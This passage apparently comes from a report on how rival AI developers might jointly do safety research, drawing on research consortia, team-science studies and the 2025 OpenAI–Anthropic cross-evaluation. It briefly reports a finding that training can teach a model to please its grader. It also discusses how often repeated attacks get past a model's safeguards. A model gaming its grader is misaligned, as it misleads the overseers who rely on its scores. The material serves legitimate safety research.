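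The Japanese results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that consortia mainly save money. Branstetter and Sakakibara found in *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) that companies that frequently took part spent more on research and got more out of it, whereas SEMATECH's members seem to have spent less. The difference could come from the type of research, the subsidies or the choice of partners, but neither study can show which.

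This evidence is hard to apply to AI mainly because many of the members were not close rivals. Japanese officials looked for companies with complementary strengths and often chose ones that did not compete directly. On average, a member competed with any given partner in only about 17 percent of the markets where it sold products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do similar research, which favours a consortium, but they also sell similar products to the same customers. The Japanese data contain few groups like that.

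### The Structural Genomics Consortium

Several large drug companies help fund the Structural Genomics Consortium, whose research anyone can use, including competitors who contribute nothing. The consortium, founded in 2003, works out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins and makes chemical probes, small molecules that researchers use to find out what a protein does. Knowing a protein's shape can help a company design a drug that fits it, but most of the expensive work comes later.

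The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) reports that it had released more than 4,000 structures and over 200 probes by June 2026. Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009), in *SGC*, credited it with 20.5 percent of the new structures that the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide public archive, released in 2008.

The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Open Science Policy* forbids its scientists to patent their results. The ban covers all their research while they hold a position there, even projects the consortium doesn't fund, unless its board approves an exception. Member companies can still patent anything they invent elsewhere, including drugs that build on the consortium's protein data.

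The ban also saves a lot of negotiation. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery*, written from inside the consortium, reports that the group has handed out thousands of samples of its chemical inhibitors with hardly any transaction costs. If each sample had come with a licence, lawyers on both sides would have had to agree on the terms.

Drug companies help pay for the Structural Genomics Consortium's research even though the results will be free to everyone. The consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* says that a member contributing 5 million euros can nominate proteins for study, join projects to make probes, put people on the board and scientific committees, and send its own scientists to work in the laboratories. Nine drug companies, including Pfizer, Bayer and Takeda, were members in the phase that ran from 2020 to 2025. A company that pays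 nothing gets the same structures but has no say in which ones come first. Governments and charities also contribute, so the consortium can survive some free-riding.

Nominating a protein could reveal to competitors what sort of drug a company is planning. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, found that the consortium acted as a go-between, so companies could disclose their research problems to it with less risk of helping their rivals. They also found that academic scientists were more willing to work on industry's problems because the arrangement also let them pursue their own goals.

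More recently, the consortium has added an exchange. Researchers who send it a purified protein and let it share the resulting data receive a list of molecules shown to bind to that protein. Contributors therefore get an answer to the question they care about, as well as the data that everyone gets. This may discourage free-riding more effectively than appealing to the common good.

RAND's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* was favourable. Investors valued the reliability of the research, and many saw the consortium as a way to reduce the risk of entering new areas of science. But the consortium commissioned the evaluation, and an important part of the evidence came from interviews with people who had chosen to work with it or fund it. Universities and companies might have published some of the same protein structures anyway, and nobody knows how many. The number of structures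 is also a poor measure of how many patients have benefited.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Unlike these consortia, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) exists mainly to prevent accidents. American nuclear power companies founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year. By then it was obvious that one company's accident could turn the public and the government against all of them.

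INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include staff from other companies, and it circulates reports of equipment failures and near misses. Executives across the industry learn how plants have scored, which makes it harder for a chief executive to ignore a bad result. Staff can be candid more easily because the scores aren't public. A company that ignores its peers still has to answer to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, unlike INPO, can close a reactor.

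American plants became much more reliable over the following decades, but it is difficult to say how much INPO contributed. Every company that operated a commercial reactor joined, so there is no comparison group, and the regulator was also becoming stricter. The companies had another advantage over AI developers. In INPO's early years most of them were utilities with regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling another utility about a faulty valve. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to work without regional monopolies and, as things stand, without government oversight.

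### Which AI safety work is similar?

Shared testing tools are probably the closest match in AI safety to the reliable equipment that every chipmaker needed. Every developer needs simulated workplaces for AI agents, methods for checking automatic graders and software for running safety tests. A developer can help build these without revealing how it trains its models. OpenAI called for better shared software after the 2025 cross-evaluation, which suggests that there is already some demand.

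Basic research on how models come to misbehave also looks promising for joint work. Højmark and colleagues found that training can teach a model to please its grader. This finding is useful to any developer that trains models in a similar way, and it would be hard for one company to keep the benefit to itself. The Japanese evidence also supports doing this sort of research jointly. Companies could run experiments that need confidential models in-house.

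Incident reports resemble what INPO circulates among nuclear utilities. Because developers run similar systems, a failure at one may be a warning to the rest. But a rival's salespeople could also use a report to win customers, which was much less of a problem for the utilities. A go-between could remove names and commercially sensitive details, although with so few leading developers, readers might easily guess where an incident happened. The go-between could also collect research problems, as the Structural Genomics Consortium does, so that a developer could ask academics to study a weakness without announcing which of its models had it.

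Rivals are less likely to share training methods that make a model safer and also more reliable or pleasant to use. Some of these methods will leak through publications and staff who change jobs, but a developer may gain a useful lead in the meantime. The Japanese companies' parallel projects suggest that if a consortium took on this work, members would give it the parts they didn't mind sharing and do the rest themselves.

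Any of these projects would need a rule about who pays. By the end of the 1980s, SEMATECH's members together contributed about $100 million a year, under a formula that tied dues to sales. The Frontier Model Forum's fund is far too small to show whether developers would keep paying if a competitor tried to pay less.

The commercial value of a piece of research can also change. Developers may at first be happy to share a test that measures how often a model makes things up. Once they advertise their scores on it, each has a reason to argue over how the test works and to hide what it did to improve its score.

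## What does working across organisations cost, and do clear roles reduce the cost?

The economists' models of joint research have two firms agree on how much research to do, but leave out the work of organising it. In practice, someone has to arrange meetings, decide who does what, explain results to people who weren't there, and redo work that two groups understood differently. Coordination cost is the time and effort people spend on aligning their work instead of doing it, and it can decide whether a joint project is worthwhile. In the worked example with two firms, cooperation raised profits by less than 3 percent, so a fairly small amount of wasted time could cancel the gain.

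### More universities, worse results

Two American researchers, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, made some of the main measurements of this cost. They began with KDI, a National Science Foundation programme that had funded 71 projects. According to the foundation's account, *Taking Stock of the KDI*, researchers at a workshop described four kinds of success: new ideas, new tools, trained students, and links with people outside the project. Cummings then surveyed the grant holders to learn what predicted success.

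*Collaborative research across disciplinary and organizational boundaries* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2005) reports on 62 projects. Projects whose lead researchers came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and had fewer good outcomes, whereas projects whose lead researchers came from more disciplines had as many good outcomes as the rest. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly. These results are discouraging for rival developers, who would also have to work across organisations.

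A larger survey, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), covered 491 projects with National Science Foundation grants. Dividing up responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators stood out as predictors of success. Projects with more universities did less coordinating, although they presumably needed more, and they also produced less.

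Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis to test whether projects with more universities had worse results because they coordinated less. They concluded that insufficient coordination explained the worse results. If so, a project with five universities could do as well as a project with one, provided its members coordinated as much. But projects with more universities may have coordinated less because it was harder for them, in which case coordinating more would take time their members needed for research.

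Cummings and Kiesler (2008), in *Who collaborates successfully?*, studied 3,911 pairs of collaborators from the larger survey. Pairs who had already done a project together had stronger working ties, and distance and differences of discipline hindered them less.

### How much the surveys can prove

In *Science Policy Research Report*, Cummings (2018) later sorted studies of science teams by how well they could show cause and effect, and put both of his own surveys with Kiesler in the weakest category. None of the studies he reviewed reached the strongest category, which required an experiment.

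The surveys relied on participants' own reports. Someone who enjoyed a project may remember both the teamwork and the results favourably, which would make coordination look more useful than it was. Success could also lead to more coordination, since a project that is going well gives people more to meet about.

Both surveys covered only funded projects, which could have distorted the comparison between single-university and multi-university projects. Cummings reports that among proposals reviewers had rated equally good, the funded ones tended to have more people and more universities. He suggests that this preference gives large teams an early advantage. But it could also make multi-university projects look worse than they are. If a panel favours proposals from many universities, it will fund some weak ones that would have been rejected had they come from a single university. Their poor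 results would then be weak evidence that coordinating across universities harms projects.

The KDI projects also date from 1998 and 1999, long before video calls were routine, so distance probably hinders teams less now. *Process makes perfect* (2026) says it still matters, and advises scattered science teams to agree on tools and meeting times early because they have fewer chances to talk informally.

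For AI developers, distance may be a smaller problem than working for different organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Slides by Cummings, posted online by INSciTS (an international network of team science researchers), list ways in which universities differ, including teaching schedules, promotion rules, ethics review, overheads and agreements about patents and licences. Some of these have no equivalent at a company, but the agreements about intellectual property do, and they would probably be much harder to negotiate between competitors.

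Institutional rules can stop even partners who want to share. In Cummings and Kiesler's *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, a researcher describes how accounting rules and legal barriers kept one university from moving equipment to a partner university that needed it, although both were working on the same project. A developer's unreleased model would be even harder to share, since the developer also has commercial reasons to keep it in-house.

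### Larger groups still publish more

Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, avoided some of the problems with self-reports by counting publications and citations. They compared the output of 549 research groups before their projects started and five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group included more institutions or disciplines.

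This complicates the 2005 finding that mixing disciplines did no harm. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things, since a project can train students and build tools without publishing much. Mixing disciplines may also cause few problems in a small group but more in a large one. Both studies found that projects spanning several institutions did worse, which makes that result somewhat more believable. The 2013 study suggests putting diverse researchers into smaller, more cohesive units.

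The wider literature has similarly mixed results. In Cummings's review, most studies that asked scientists about their teamwork found that larger teams were less well coordinated, while most studies that counted publications and patents, including one of 32.5 million teams, found that larger teams produced more. Both findings could be right if the extra people and expertise add more to a team's output than the time spent coordinating takes away.

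But publication counts leave out teams that fell apart, and they can get a team's size wrong. Cummings gives the example of a five-person team that replaces departing members until nine people have worked on the project, although only five are named on the paper. The advantage of size may also depend on how one measures success. The University of Surrey's *Bigger and more diverse isn't always better* (2023) describes an analysis of 1.4 million papers in which large teams often had more impact but struggled to publish in the top journals.

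### Why the cost grows with size

Some of the cost is a matter of arithmetic. In a group of n people, each person could need to talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A group of six people has 15 possible pairs, and a group of 24 has 276. The second group is four times as large but has more than 18 times as many pairs.

A large project can avoid most of these links by splitting into groups and giving each group one liaison, a member who handles contact with the other groups. Four groups of six people have 15 pairs each, or 60 in total, and the four liaisons add 6 more. The table compares several ways of organising the same 24 people.

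| Arrangement | Pairs inside groups | Pairs of liaisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 24 | 276 | 0 | 276 |
| Two groups of 12 | 132 | 1 | 133 |
| Four groups of 6 | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Six groups of 4 | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Twelve groups of 2 | 12 | 66 | 78 |

Splitting the project into ever smaller groups eventually stops helping, because the liaisons become a large group themselves. Relying on liaisons also creates problems that the table doesn't show. A question between ordinary members of different groups has to pass through two liaisons, either of whom may misunderstand it. A group that loses its liaison is cut off until it finds another.

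The table gives every link the same weight, which is wrong for competing companies. Suppose two developers each assign 12 people to a project. If everyone worked together freely, 144 of the 276 pairs would connect people at different companies, and lawyers and managers would worry about those pairs. With one liaison at each company, only one pair would connect the two companies. Liaisons therefore save rivals much more trouble than they save two departments of the same university.

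How far a project should be split depends on how much people need each other's work. Cummings imagines an official who can spend a remaining $1.5 million on either one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. The large team has 105 possible pairs of scientists, while the three small teams have 30 in total. Cummings expects the large team to publish more if its members can work fairly independently, and the small teams to publish more if the work is complex and all the members depend on each other.

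Cummings notes that some academic teams split up the money after winning a grant and do their research separately. The loose design of OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-evaluation was therefore not unique to rivals.

### When the partners work for companies

A study of internet standards comes closer to the situation of AI developers. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical rules that let computers communicate over the internet. Anyone can propose a rule by submitting a draft, and co-authors often work for different companies. In *Fast Success and Slow Failure*, Mors and Waguespack (2021) followed 5,250 team-written drafts first submitted between 1995 and 2003, with authors from 1,715 organisations in all. For each team, they calculated the share of author pairs with different employers.

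Mors and Waguespack could also observe failed projects, which most studies of research teams miss. The Task Force never formally rejects a draft, but a draft expires if nobody updates it for 180 days, so the researchers could measure how long each team took to publish or give up.

Teams that crossed organisations or long distances succeeded faster than other teams but took longer to fail. Mors and Waguespack think this is because people know such teams are troublesome and join one only when the idea looks especially good, so good ideas succeed quickly. But if the idea turns out to be bad, people who have put a lot of effort into working together are reluctant to give up and find it harder to have the awkward conversation about stopping.

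If they are right, some of the cost of crossing organisations comes from projects that should have ended sooner. This could be a particular problem for joint safety research. Neither company would want to be the one to end a safety project, especially after announcing it, and the researchers would have plenty of other work. A fixed end date would help, since the project would then stop unless both companies renewed it.

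The study doesn't show that rivals can collaborate on secret work. Its measure records only whether two authors had different employers, not whether those employers competed. The drafts were public from the start. Many of the companies presumably also wanted a common standard, because equipment that can't communicate with other equipment is hard to sell.

### What clear roles can do

Dividing up responsibility was one of the best predictors of success in the 2007 survey. It is part of role clarity, which means knowing what you must do, what others will do and who decides. The Human Genome Project learned from experience to divide its work. John Sulston, who ran one of its main centres in Britain, recalled that "at first everyone did everything." The centre later recruited people with different skills and gave them different jobs, because this was faster and more accurate.

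Cummings and Kiesler, who retell this story, also warn that a fixed division of labour may not suit every part of a scientific project, because researchers sometimes need to change their goals or tasks halfway through. Reading DNA at scale was repetitive and had a known end point, but much of AI safety research has neither feature. Giving everyone a precise task may therefore work better for running an agreed set of tests than for finding out why a model behaves strangely.

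Psychologists who study workplaces distinguish role ambiguity, when someone doesn't know what their job requires, from role conflict, when different people demand incompatible things from them. *Four Wellbeing Patterns and their Antecedents in Millennials at Work* reports that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, link both to low job satisfaction and poor health.

The findings on performance are more mixed. *Role Stress, Job Burnout, and Job Performance in Construction Project Managers* found that managers who were unsure of their role performed worse, consistent with earlier studies in other settings. Role conflict made no significant difference, although earlier research had suggested it would. One possible explanation in the paper is that conflicting demands do little harm when people's duties are otherwise clear.

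That would be encouraging for joint safety research, where some role conflict is unavoidable. A developer's employee on a joint project has to help the project and protect the employer's secrets, and a clear rule about which information is off limits might make that conflict tolerable. But construction managers are a distant comparison, because the contractors and clients whose demands they have to reconcile all want the same building finished. The employee's two duties may require opposite actions.

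### Written collaboration plans

Collaborators can make roles clear by discussing them before the work begins and writing down what they agree. *Comprehensive Collaboration Plans* (Hall, Vogel and Crowston, 2019) sets out a framework for this that had been in development since at least 2014. The framework covers ten topics, including leadership, communication, conflict, budgets, and whether the project needs a team at all.

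In *Operationalization, implementation, and evaluation of Collaboration Planning*, Rolland, Scholl and colleagues (2020) turned the framework into a guided discussion of up to 90 minutes. They offered it to 26 medical research teams at the University of Wisconsin, and 13 accepted. The discussions revealed that none of the teams had an explicit plan for managing its information. One team made decisions by email and text message without recording them anywhere permanent. Another had lost its records of several failed experiments when a technician left and took the personal notebook that contained them.

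All 15 people who answered the follow-up survey found the discussion at least somewhat valuable, but 24 participants didn't answer. When the study appeared, only six of the 13 teams had submitted the written plan the organisers had asked for, and one of those was four sentences long. Small teams may not have thought a plan was worth writing. Rolland and colleagues thought one project hardly counted as team science because its two laboratories needed so little contact.

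Rolland then revised the questions, and the university made the discussion a condition of funding. *Optimizing an evidence-based team-building intervention for dissemination* (Rolland, Venkatesh and Brasier, 2025) tested the new version with 11 teams. Participants rated statements such as "I can describe the research vision of this team" on a five-point scale, before and after the session. Among the 41 people who answered both times, the average score rose from 4.00 to 4.34.

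The increase was statistically significant but doesn't prove much. Most of these participants already thought their teams were fairly clear about things, and most individual scores didn't change. There was no comparison group, and Rolland designed and led the sessions and helped to evaluate them. People answered the second survey soon after a pleasant discussion of their teamwork, when they were likely to feel positive about it. Neither study measured whether a plan led to better research.

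The teams initially agreed least about authorship and conflict, yet the scores for authorship barely changed. A short discussion may settle where to keep the minutes, but questions on which people have something to lose take longer, and rival developers would have many more of them.

Still, writing a plan takes little effort, and rivals could do it without revealing any secrets. The plan could list the tests each company will run, the format of the results and the date by which each company must deliver them. The hardest part would be saying who decides when the companies disagree. The leader of a university project can usually settle an argument about method, but an OpenAI manager has no authority over anyone at Anthropic. The plan would have to specify which decisions each company can make alone and what happens if they can't agree on the rest.

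### Teams within a larger team

A project that spans several organisations often resembles a team of teams. *Implementing an evidence-based competency model for science team training and evaluation* uses the term "multi-team system" and notes that members may have to set aside their differences to reach their common goals. Each team also has its own goals. For example, engineers building one part of a space telescope want to finish it on time and within their budget, even if a small delay would save another team months of work.

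In a single organisation, a manager above two teams can decide which one should change its schedule. Competing developers have no such manager, and each developer's own goals include winning customers from the others.

Splitting a team into two groups can make collaboration harder. The 2015 National Research Council report describes research on teams whose members worked in different places. Conflict was highest and trust lowest in teams made up of two groups, each in its own location. Researchers have also found that members of such teams tend to form in-groups and out-groups and to disparage the other side. A project between two developers would have the same structure, and the two groups would already be competitors.

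A third partner, such as a university, might make the division less stark. It would also add links, and if one developer funded the university's research, the other might not see the university as neutral.

### What changes when the partners are rivals

Dividing up the work is the academic advice that applies best to rival developers, who have even more reason than universities to follow it. But when people work separately, their methods diverge. After the cross-evaluation, OpenAI wanted more standardisation. The two companies had avoided that coordination the first time, but they would need it to get results they could compare directly.

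Liaisons are more of a problem. In a university project, a liaison's job is to pass information on. A developer's liaison would also have to hold some back, and the other company couldn't always tell when. If a liaison reports that a test "didn't work," the test may have been badly designed, or it may have revealed something embarrassing about the developer's next model. A partner that suspects it is being misled may stop relying on the liaison's reports, even when they are true.

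Contacts between competitors also need legal checks, partly because of competition law, and these would add to the delays that complex projects already face. The National Research Council cites a study of 120 software and hardware projects in which working across cities and time zones was associated with slow replies, repeated requests for clarification and work that had to be redone. If each company's lawyers take two working days to clear a message, a question and its answer take at least four days, and a follow-up question and its answer bring the total to at least eight. With delays that long, researchers who can ask a colleague nearby will soon stop asking the other company.

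The lawyers could reduce the delay by approving types of information in advance. They might review only messages about unreleased models, for instance, and let researchers discuss test software and published models freely. This would also clarify roles, and would probably help the researchers more than a general statement of the project's vision.

Staff moves between competitors can both hinder and help joint work. A company may worry that its liaison will learn how a rival works and then take a job there, or that a departing researcher will take the company's secrets to a rival. It may respond by sending someone who knows very little, which reduces the risk but makes the meetings fairly useless. But staff moves also mean that researchers in this field often have former colleagues at competing companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Cummings and Kiesler's finding about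 familiar partners suggests that former colleagues would work together more easily than strangers, although none of the pairs in that survey had to worry about a competitor's trade secrets.

Departures also affect record-keeping. The Wisconsin team that lost its technician's notebook could have avoided the loss with a shared file. Rivals would need a shared record of what they had agreed, and each company would need a private record of how it did its part. Someone would have to make sure that the shared and private records still matched after the people who wrote them had left.

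### A neutral coordinator

One remedy is to appoint a coordinator who works for neither company. The coordinator could keep the schedule, circulate the agreed methods, collect each developer's results and check that they were comparable. If a company was late, the coordinator could press it without seeming to act for a competitor. Rolland did a smaller version of this job in Wisconsin, where 98 percent of those who answered the second survey found her effective. The Structural Genomics Consortium had a more demanding role, taking research requests from drug companies that didn't want their competitors to know what they were working on.

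A coordinator reduces the number of links only when more than three developers work together. Ten developers whose liaisons all talk to each other have 45 links, and a coordinator would reduce these to ten. Three developers have three links either way, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain little from a coordinator who only passed on messages.

The larger benefit would be that each developer could give the coordinator detailed results in confidence, and the coordinator could combine them into findings that didn't reveal whose model had failed which test. The companies could then do closer joint research than in the cross-evaluation, without showing each other their data. But if only two or three companies took part, each could subtract its own results from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

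A coordinator could also help end failing projects. If the companies agreed at the start on what would count as failure, the coordinator could announce that the project had failed by that standard, and neither company would have to take the blame for leaving.

The coordinator wouldn't need much authority over the researchers. The National Research Council describes a study of 101 virtual teams. When teams worked mostly at a distance, performance was linked to shared leadership and to supports such as fair rewards and regular, open communication, but had no significant link to traditional top-down leadership. A coordinator can organise the communication but can't offer the rewards, because the researchers' pay and promotion still depend on their employers.

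For the same reason, a coordinator can't make the companies candid. It can combine only the results it receives, and a developer that leaves out its worst results may never be caught. An auditor with access to the models could check for omissions, but would need far more access than companies normally give a coordinator.

A coordinator would also find it hard to stay neutral. The job requires enough technical knowledge to spot a misleading result, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers, used to, or hope to in future. The developers would probably pay the coordinator's salary as well, and the largest contributor could threaten to leave. Even an independent coordinator would have little power over the ordinary decisions that slow joint projects down. If a company promised an expert's time and then moved that expert to a product launch, the coordinator could complain but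 couldn't reverse the decision.

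## Can rival developers agree on shared terms and measurements?

A coordinator can compare two companies' results only if both measured the same thing. Scientists often use one word in different senses without noticing, which is partly why, in 2015, the National Academies advised scattered teams to develop a common vocabulary. Among rivals, a company may also understand a proposed definition but oppose it because it makes the company's model look bad.

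### A museum that worked without agreement

Groups can cooperate without a common vocabulary if they have something they can all use. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes how this worked at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, who founded and funded the museum, wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped scientists would add credibility to their conservation work. The university wanted prestige, and the local trappers who supplied some of the animals wanted money.

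Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for something, such as a dataset or form, that groups with different aims can all use without agreeing on everything. It must be flexible enough to suit each group but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum.

- Repositories are ordered collections, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group takes what it needs.
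- Ideal types are usefully vague descriptions. No single animal matches the concept of a species exactly, but everyone could use it.
- Coincident boundaries have the same outline and different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones.
- Standardised forms put information from distant places into one format. Collectors filled one in for each animal they caught.

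Grinnell also set exact rules for preserving specimens, labelling them and taking notes. Amateurs could follow these rules without learning any evolutionary theory, because they covered only how to do the work. The trappers were harder to persuade. Alexander complained that they kept breaking skulls by hitting the animals on the head, and that they were annoyed by the extra care the museum wanted in skinning.

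The trappers are an encouraging precedent for rival developers, since they contributed to the science without caring about it. But a common format doesn't make people share the information they record in it. Grinnell admitted that the federal Biological Survey would write up the museum's Alaskan mammals faster, but he wanted his own staff to do it because he was trying to make the museum the scientific authority on the West Coast.

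AI developers could use an incident database as a repository and a reporting template as a standardised form. OpenAI and Anthropic already had something like a coincident boundary in their 2025 cross-evaluation, where they reported on the same set of models but used different tests.

### Trading zones in physics

The historian of science Peter Galison had a similar idea while studying how physicists work with people who don't share their assumptions. *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) describes a "trading zone" as an area in which groups coordinate part of their work without agreeing on what it means. Galison compares this to swapping a salt shaker for a statuette. One trader may see the statuette as a religious object and the other as a decoration, but they only have to agree on the swap.

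His best-known case is radar, which American theoretical physicists and radio engineers needed each other to build during the Second World War. The engineers replaced a complicated component, on paper, with a basic circuit that gave the same output for each input. The physicist Julian Schwinger adopted this method and later applied it to particle collisions, ignoring any detail that didn't affect the final state. The engineers' way of calculating changed theoretical physics even though the physicists had more prestige and ran the programme. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* uses the same radar laboratory to argue that big, unusual projects practically have to create an in-between language.

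Safety researchers can also study a model through its inputs and outputs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models. But the physicists and engineers cooperated because Britain was being bombed and the Allies might lose the war without radar, and rival developers don't have that reason to cooperate.

The smallest trading zone Galison describes was a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians and physicists were both trying to count curves of a certain kind in a geometric space. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425, and the physicists, using methods the mathematicians could not understand, got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and when they corrected it, they got the physicists' number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

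Neither side had to understand the other's methods, because both knew they were counting the same thing and that there was a right answer. AI safety has few quantities like that. If two developers disagree about how deceptive a model is, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may just mean different things by deception.

### Does a shared understanding improve results?

Psychologists have tried to measure how much it helps a team to have a shared mental model, which is a common understanding of the task and the team. For example, a sales team has one if all its members count the same profit as success. Psychologists usually study shared mental models alongside transactive memory, which means knowing who knows what, such as which colleague has the latest figures.

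DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between team performance and team knowledge, which included shared mental models and knowing who knows what. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Team knowledge accounted for about 14 percent (0.38 squared) of the variation in performance, and about half of that remained after allowing for how cohesive the teams were and how their members behaved. Knowing who knows what had a stronger link to performance (0.44) than shared mental models did (0.32).

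That last result did not hold when Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, extended the analysis to 128 studies. The overall correlation was still 0.35, but shared mental models now had the stronger correlation, at 0.39 against 0.29. Results also depend on the measures researchers use. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, which combined 23 studies, found meaningful differences between methods. The 2010 analysis found a correlation of 0.44 when people rated a team's performance and 0.31 when researchers used objective measures, so some of the apparent benefit may come from raters who like a team that seems well organised. These psychologists also lacked a shared vocabulary and used more than 50 terms for the ideas they were studying.

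Teams that depend heavily on outsiders may gain the most from shared knowledge. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found a correlation of 0.41 between shared knowledge and success in such teams, and suggested that shared knowledge matters more when little else holds a team together. A joint safety project would be one of these teams, since its members would rely on lawyers, managers and engineers at several companies. But these are correlations, and as with the surveys of coordination, the success may have come before the shared knowledge.

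Rivals would also find some of this knowledge risky to share. A list of who at OpenAI understands a particular training method would help a joint project, but it would be even more useful to a competitor's recruiters.

### Workshops for finding hidden disagreements

People can't clear up a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative at Michigan State University runs workshops in which members of a research team compare their assumptions. *Responding to unacknowledged disciplinary differences with the Toolbox dialogue method* (Hubbs, O'Rourke and Orzack, 2021) explains the procedure.

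A Toolbox workshop usually takes three to four hours. Participants first work alone, rating statements such as "Scientific research must be hypothesis driven" and "Value-neutral scientific research is possible." A facilitator then leads a discussion of the ratings for 60 to 90 minutes. One scientist may think the statement about hypotheses is obviously true, while a colleague rarely uses hypotheses. The ratings are meant to get people talking and aren't a validated psychological test. Afterwards the participants make something together, such as a diagram of how their ideas connect. According to the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative's *Toolbox Sessions*, the organisers tailor the statements to each team beforehand and follow up with a report and a meeting about next steps.

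More than 370 teams used the method in its first 15 years, but there is less evidence about what they gained. *Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue*, which draws on 20 workshops, found that participants became significantly more likely to hold a view on philosophical questions about science, but this doesn't show that their research improved. The Swiss research network td-net also advises against using the original version with groups that include people from outside research, who may not be familiar with the issues.

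Differences in status can also keep people from speaking openly. In a discussion below their article, Hubbs and a colleague pointed to research on how people silence themselves in front of those with more power. An employee of an AI developer might give the rating their employer would prefer, especially with a competitor in the room.

A version for AI safety could ask people to rate the statement "A model that refuses to answer is safer than one that sometimes gets the answer wrong." An hour of discussion might then reveal a disagreement that the two companies would otherwise discover only after running their tests.

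### "Robustness" and "alignment"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk uses an international definition of robustness: a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances." A machine learning researcher might test this by measuring how often a model fails across many realistic situations, while a security researcher cares more about whether an attacker can make it fail.

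These can give very different answers for the same model. Suppose a model resists a particular kind of attack 99 percent of the time. That sounds robust, but if each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the first researcher reports a 1 percent failure rate, and the second reports that a patient attacker will probably get through. OpenAI used "robust" in both senses in its report on the cross-evaluation, for how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them and for o3's good results across a range of difficult scenarios. A social scientist on the same project might use it in a third sense, since in economics a robust finding is one that survives reasonable changes to the analysis. In that sense, the finding that a model is easy to break could be robust.

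"Alignment" is used even less consistently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. OpenAI counts following standing instructions over a user's conflicting request as part of being aligned. Researchers who study public opinion sometimes use the word differently, as when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used it for how closely language models' answers to survey questions matched those of American demographic groups.

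Suppose a shop uses a model as a sales assistant and tells it not to discuss politics. A customer asks for its opinion on gun laws, and the model declines to give one. The model passes OpenAI's sort of test. Under Christiano's definition, it is aligned with the shop but perhaps not with the customer. The opinion researchers have no answer to compare with their survey. If a joint study combined these three results into one alignment score, nobody could interpret it. The researchers could avoid this by writing down whose wishes count and what the model has to do, and they would have little reason to resist agreeing on this question.

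### What the cross-evaluation could and couldn't compare

OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" in the cross-evaluation, because the companies differed in their access to and familiarity with the models. It also changed its internal tests as little as possible, which left small inconsistencies.

Some of the obstacles were mundane. Developers can give a model instructions at several levels. OpenAI and Anthropic structure these levels differently, so OpenAI left out its tests of one level. In one test it did run, the model had to protect a password and give a set reply to anyone who got it wrong. OpenAI's o3 kept the password secret but replied with a standard refusal, which would pass a test of secrecy but fail a test of obedience. Another test was too easy to separate the best models, since o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores.

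In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused more often and OpenAI's reasoning models got more answers wrong. Which model ranks higher in such tests can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A refuses 70, gets 15 right and 15 wrong. Model B refuses 10, gets 50 right and 40 wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
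| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 15% | 40% | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 18% | 80% | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions it answered | 50% | 44% | B |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 15% | 50% | B |

All four measures are reasonable. The developer of Model A could argue in good faith for the first two, because a safe model should decline to answer when appropriate, and the developer of Model B could reply, also in good faith, that a model that refuses most questions isn't much use. OpenAI reported both the refusals and the errors, which was fair to Anthropic. But if the companies had to choose a single score to publish, each would know in advance which one suited it, and a Toolbox workshop would only help them understand why they disagreed.

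### Common benchmarks and incident definitions

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic groups, released a shared safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. People from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop it, and it covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and bad specialist advice. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic still used their own internal tests on each other's models. A public benchmark can be good enough for comparing products without measuring what safety researchers most want to know.

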